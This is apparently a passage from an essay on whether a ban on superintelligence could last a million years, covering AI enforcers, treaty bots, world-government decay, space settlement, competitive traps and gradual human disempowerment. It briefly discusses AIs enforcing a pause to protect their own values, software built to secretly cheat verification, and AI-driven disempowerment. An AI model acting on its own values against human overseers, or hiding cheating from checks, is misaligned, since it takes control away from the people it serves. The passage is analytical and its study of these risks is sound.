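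Computers can also copy information exactly and repair damage. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies of its values in different places, each with a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in any given year is 1 in 10²⁰, which adds up to about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. AIs that drift from their original goals can return to an earlier state, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

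Finally, AIs could do the work of soldiers, police and officials. If they stayed loyal, nobody could bribe them or lead them in a coup. These mechanisms could preserve almost any set of values, as well as a ban on superintelligence.

They work only if the AIs actually pursue the institution's aims. The AIs don't have to be superintelligent, so Hobson's rules allow them. But the plan would still need people to solve alignment for human-level AI, then trust vast numbers of such AIs with every important weapon. Aligning human-level AI is probably easier than aligning a superintelligence, because people can understand and test a machine that thinks at their own level. But error correction makes a mistake more serious, because it would preserve a flaw in the original values just as it preserves everything else.

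Success would also weaken the case for the ban. If people could align AIs that well, they might use them to build a friendly superintelligence, as Plan A intends. The ban would make sense only if the alignment methods stopped working on more capable machines, or if people wanted to stay in charge for its own sake.

The AIs might impose the ban themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first human-level AIs may see that they can't align a superintelligence either, and that influential groups of them might then enforce a long pause. One reader thought this unlikely and expected any such AI to favour faster progress. The pause would protect whatever those AIs valued, so people would benefit only if the AIs cared about them.

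Rival governments would have particular trouble trusting a shared enforcer. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that two sides would build together to enforce an agreement. In 2015 an annual programming contest asked for software that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons but secretly cheated. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Engineers now have better ways to check software, and AI can help them, but AI can also help hide this kind of cheating.

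Assadi names some stabilizers that don't depend on AI. Reliable lie detectors would help leaders prove they meant to keep an agreement, and countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke the agreement. Medicine that stopped ageing could keep the same leaders in office for longer, but even if each leader gained Bostrom's 1,400 extra years, a million years would take about 700 leaders in a row.

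### Renewing the ban every generation

The ban might last without being locked in, if each generation kept it for its own reasons and taught the next one why it exists. People could then correct their ancestors' mistakes, which a locked-in institution might not allow.

A million years is about 40,000 generations of 25 years. For an even chance that every generation keeps the ban on building superintelligence, each can have at most about a 1 in 58,000 chance of dropping it.

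But dropping the ban need not be fatal if people restore it in time. If only 1% of lapses lasted long enough for somebody to build an unfriendly superintelligence, the ban could lapse about once every 14,000 years and people would still have an even chance of lasting a million years. No government has lasted nearly 14,000 years, but going that long between lapses is a much less absurd target than never lapsing at all.

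How many lapses are fatal depends on how hard the machine is to build. People will usually have time to change their minds if building it takes a decade of work in enormous factories, but almost never if every library has the instructions and a home computer can run the result. Generational renewal therefore works best in a world where people have dismantled the chip industry and forgotten much of what they knew about AI, but they would also have given up most of AI's benefits.

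### Do world governments rot?

A single government that enforced the ban everywhere might become more likely to fail as it aged, a possibility the economist Robin Hanson raises in *Will World Government Rot?*. Large software systems decay as programmers add features, because the parts come to depend on one another and every change gets harder to make. Eventually somebody replaces the whole system. Laws also become more tangled, though a ruler sometimes simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older companies grow more slowly, and empires have risen and fallen.

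Competition usually replaces institutions that have decayed. A new company takes the old one's customers, and an industry with many companies keeps improving even while some of them decline. A world government would have no competitor ready to replace it if it decayed.

Hanson asks whether such a government would rot and doesn't claim to know. He later added to his post a reference to a 2023 study, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, of how long hundreds of premodern states survived. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding, then levelled off. A lasting ban needs that risk to keep falling. Premodern states may be a poor guide, though, because neighbours conquered many of them, and a world government would have no neighbours.

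Hanson wonders whether keeping the system simple and modular would be enough. A reader of the post similarly suggested that a world government should handle planetary threats, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else to smaller units that can fail separately. That is good advice for most of government, but it helps less with a ban on superintelligence, because one region's failure to enforce the ban could kill everybody.

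A government that did not rot might be worse, because it could be very good at pursuing bad goals, as Hanson worries in *Beware Competent World Govt*. *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that weak government may have helped cultures adapt in the past by leaving them to compete. Stronger government could let a culture drift further into dysfunction before anything corrected it. Hobson's two tests therefore conflict, because a government strong enough to stop ruinous competition would also suppress some of the competition that exposes its mistakes.

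### A ban among the stars

A civilization that wants to last a very long time has good reasons to leave Earth, but every independent settlement is another place where the ban can fail. For a single world to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of failure must be at most 7 in 10 million per year. If there are a thousand settlements and a failure in any of them is fatal to all, the risk in each must be a thousand times lower, at 7 in 10 billion per year.

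Distance makes enforcement much harder. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a report of a forbidden project would arrive long after somebody had finished it. Each settlement would need its own inspectors, and nobody on Earth could tell whether those inspectors were still loyal. Within the solar system, a single authority is conceivable, because a message from Neptune takes only about four hours to reach Earth. Sandberg's estimate of 10 trillion people in the solar system suggests that staying there would still leave room for a very large population.

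The odds are much better if settlements can defend themselves. Suppose each of a thousand settlements has a 50% chance of failing over some long period, but no failure can spread. The chance that all of them fail is then about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Assadi notes that the physics of space may favour defence, but that defence would have to work against a superintelligence. Assadi also notes that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but this will take tens of billions of years, which is too late to help within Hobson's billion years.

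The wider argument about space settlement depends on the same uncertainty. An article in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonizing the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, rejects this Hobbesian picture and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. If people stay at home to protect a ban, the government has to permanently stop everyone who wants to leave.

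Even a ban that stopped all humans from building superintelligence would not apply to the aliens that Soares expects, and a superintelligence they built could arrive within Hobson's billion years.

### Competition that nobody chose

A world can fail Hobson's second test even without superintelligence or anyone intending harm. In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

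In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) named this kind of trap after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In one of the essay's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches the filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch it off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

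*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* finds the essay too pessimistic and argues that niceness can win if people are slightly less than wholly selfish. In the lake example, slight kindness alone is not enough. A farmer who counts other people's losses at 5% of their value would value a $300 filter at only about $51, so he wouldn't buy it. Slight kindness could be enough if farmers also acted on it by punishing cheats, since 999 farmers who each gave 50 cents a month could pay for regular inspections.

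Over very long periods, though, cheats need only a small advantage to spread. A group that starts as one-millionth of the population and grows just 0.1% a year faster than everyone else will make up half of it in about 14,000 years. A society that wants to stay nice therefore needs some kind of authority to prevent such groups from growing.

Assadi sees three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence, which would let people ignore their rivals. If none of them exists, it is hard to see what else would work. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least:

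P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no defensive advantage)

Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing, and the whole calculation assumes that nothing destroys humanity first. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance gets a 12.5% chance that all of them are missing. To get below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard about a 78% chance. An evolutionary future might also turn out well, since Assadi defines it by the lack of choice rather than by its outcome. Few people now would want to go back to hunting and gathering.

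Alexander's solution is a "Gardener", which would look after human values everywhere. He considers an authoritarian society as an alternative, but expects it to lose to foreign civilizations with fewer restraints. A Gardener that could not lose would be very close to the friendly superintelligence that Hobson ruled out. A world government would have no foreign rivals on Earth, so it might be enough until people spread to other stars.

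### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what uncontrolled competition would do in space. In the model, colonists send out "seeds" that settle new star systems, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty system, so the first to arrive gets it. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is:

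G = N / A

N is the number of seeds it launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the very front of the expansion, G falls to 1. If G were higher, some colonists could give up a little growth to travel faster, pull ahead without dying out, and become the new front.

Suppose a colony has enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds, and one in 1,000 survives. A colony that uses half its resources to live well can launch only 500, so the average number of its descendants at the frontier halves with every generation and falls to about a millionth after 20. The colonists who remain at the frontier care mainly about staying there. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns everything easy to burn and leaves ash behind. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization.

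This result depends on many generations of selection. *Space races* points out that if ships can travel very far in one trip, settlers need only a few generations, so selection has less time to act. People with good values might also compete hard at first and enjoy their resources once they are safe, a strategy that Assadi traces to Shulman. This works only if they keep their values while they wait and eventually become safe.

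Coordination could also prevent the race. Hanson (2008) concludes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In the 1998 model, even colonists who cared only about the race would probably not leave the solar system until economic growth slowed, so people might have time to agree on rules. But the colonists on every ship would have to keep following those rules beyond the reach of anyone who could enforce them. Ensuring that is as hard as enforcing the ban itself, and a civilization that can't do it may be safer staying at home.

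### Losing influence gradually

Competition could also make people on Earth lose their influence permanently, even if no AI rebels or comes close to superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and culture have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, soldiers, voters and audiences. If AI can fill those roles, institutions that rely less on people will tend to outcompete the rest. A state that gets its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some oil-rich governments today.

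A ban on superintelligence would not prevent this, because the AI of 2026 can already do a lot of valuable work and most proposed bans would let people keep using it.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than with no one, because companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who would get rich and choose what to buy. The critic asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians also lose control. An author replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if the critic's assumptions didn't fail completely, and expected legal rights for AIs to be the first weak point. The difference may be small for most people, who would lose their influence either way.

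Others argue that alignment would solve the problem. If every person had an AI that did what they wanted, it could warn them that they were losing control and help them organize. One participant doubted that an obedient AI could supply wisdom that its owner lacked. People often prefer not to hear bad news or question their beliefs, and an AI that respects this is still doing what they want. Another participant estimated that if only 1% of people took the advice, human influence might shrink a hundredfold but not vanish. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another discussion of the paper, a participant could not tell whether the doubt expressed in the paper is that everybody would get a loyal AI or that loyal AIs would be enough.

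In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) says the paper underestimates how people would react. The paper describes feedback loops that all make matters worse, and a society that slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. Historically, people have resisted and redirected new technologies. Jedlička expects political conflict over AI to start early, because people respond to what they think is coming, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank.

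Events in 2026 give this some support, since public alarm grew and members of Congress proposed bans while most people still had their jobs. But strikes work because employers need workers, so people would have to win lasting protections while they still have that leverage. Countries that adopted the protections would also need some way to avoid losing to those that didn't.

People without power might still live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that even a superintelligence with only slight goodwill might keep humanity comfortable, because that would take only a tiny share of the universe's resources. A critic answered that a billionaire could easily spare you a few dollars but doesn't. Another reader pointed out that people do spend some money on saving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough. This future could meet Hobson's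 weaker standard, but it depends on developers getting alignment partly right by luck, and slightly less goodwill could mean extinction.

### The other dangers of waiting

A world that holds back superintelligence still has to survive other existential risks. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, with AI accounting for 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics came next at 1 in 30. Ord's estimates for all the risks other than AI combine to roughly 9%.

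In a 2022 forecasting tournament (Karger and colleagues, 2023), people with excellent forecasting records gave humanity a median 1% chance of going extinct by 2100, including 0.38% from AI. Experts gave 6%, including 3% from AI. The table subtracts the AI risk and assumes the remaining risk stays constant.

| Estimate | Risk without AI | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, all other causes | about 9% a century | 760 years |
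| Experts in the tournament | about 3% by 2100 | 1,800 years |
| Best forecasters in the tournament | about 0.6% by 2100 | 8,700 years |
| Ord, natural causes only | 0.01% a century | 690,000 years |

Subtracting medians is crude, and Ord's figures also include disasters that people survive but never recover from. Still, the estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and none of the human-made risks is low enough for humanity to last a million years. Natural risks such as supervolcanoes are much smaller, but even they would have to fall for humanity to last a billion years.

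*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is a poor reason to oppose a pause. Nearly all the risk over the next thousand years comes from people, so a world that could cooperate well enough to hold back superintelligence could probably control other dangerous technologies too. The argument is fairly strong for nuclear war, since a lasting ban requires the great powers to get along. It is weaker for engineered pandemics, because inspectors who are good at finding data centres may not notice a small laboratory. If the ban did nothing to lower the other risks, a thousand-year pause would have a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe, by Ord's figures.

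A disaster short of extinction could also end the ban. Suppose civilization collapses once every 10,000 years and always recovers, or about 100 times in a million years. Each time, the survivors would lose the inspectors and treaties along with the chip factories, and their descendants would eventually reinvent computers, perhaps with no record of why their ancestors had banned superintelligence. For humanity to have an even chance of getting through all 100 recoveries, each new civilization would need a 99.3% chance of recognizing the danger and stopping in time.
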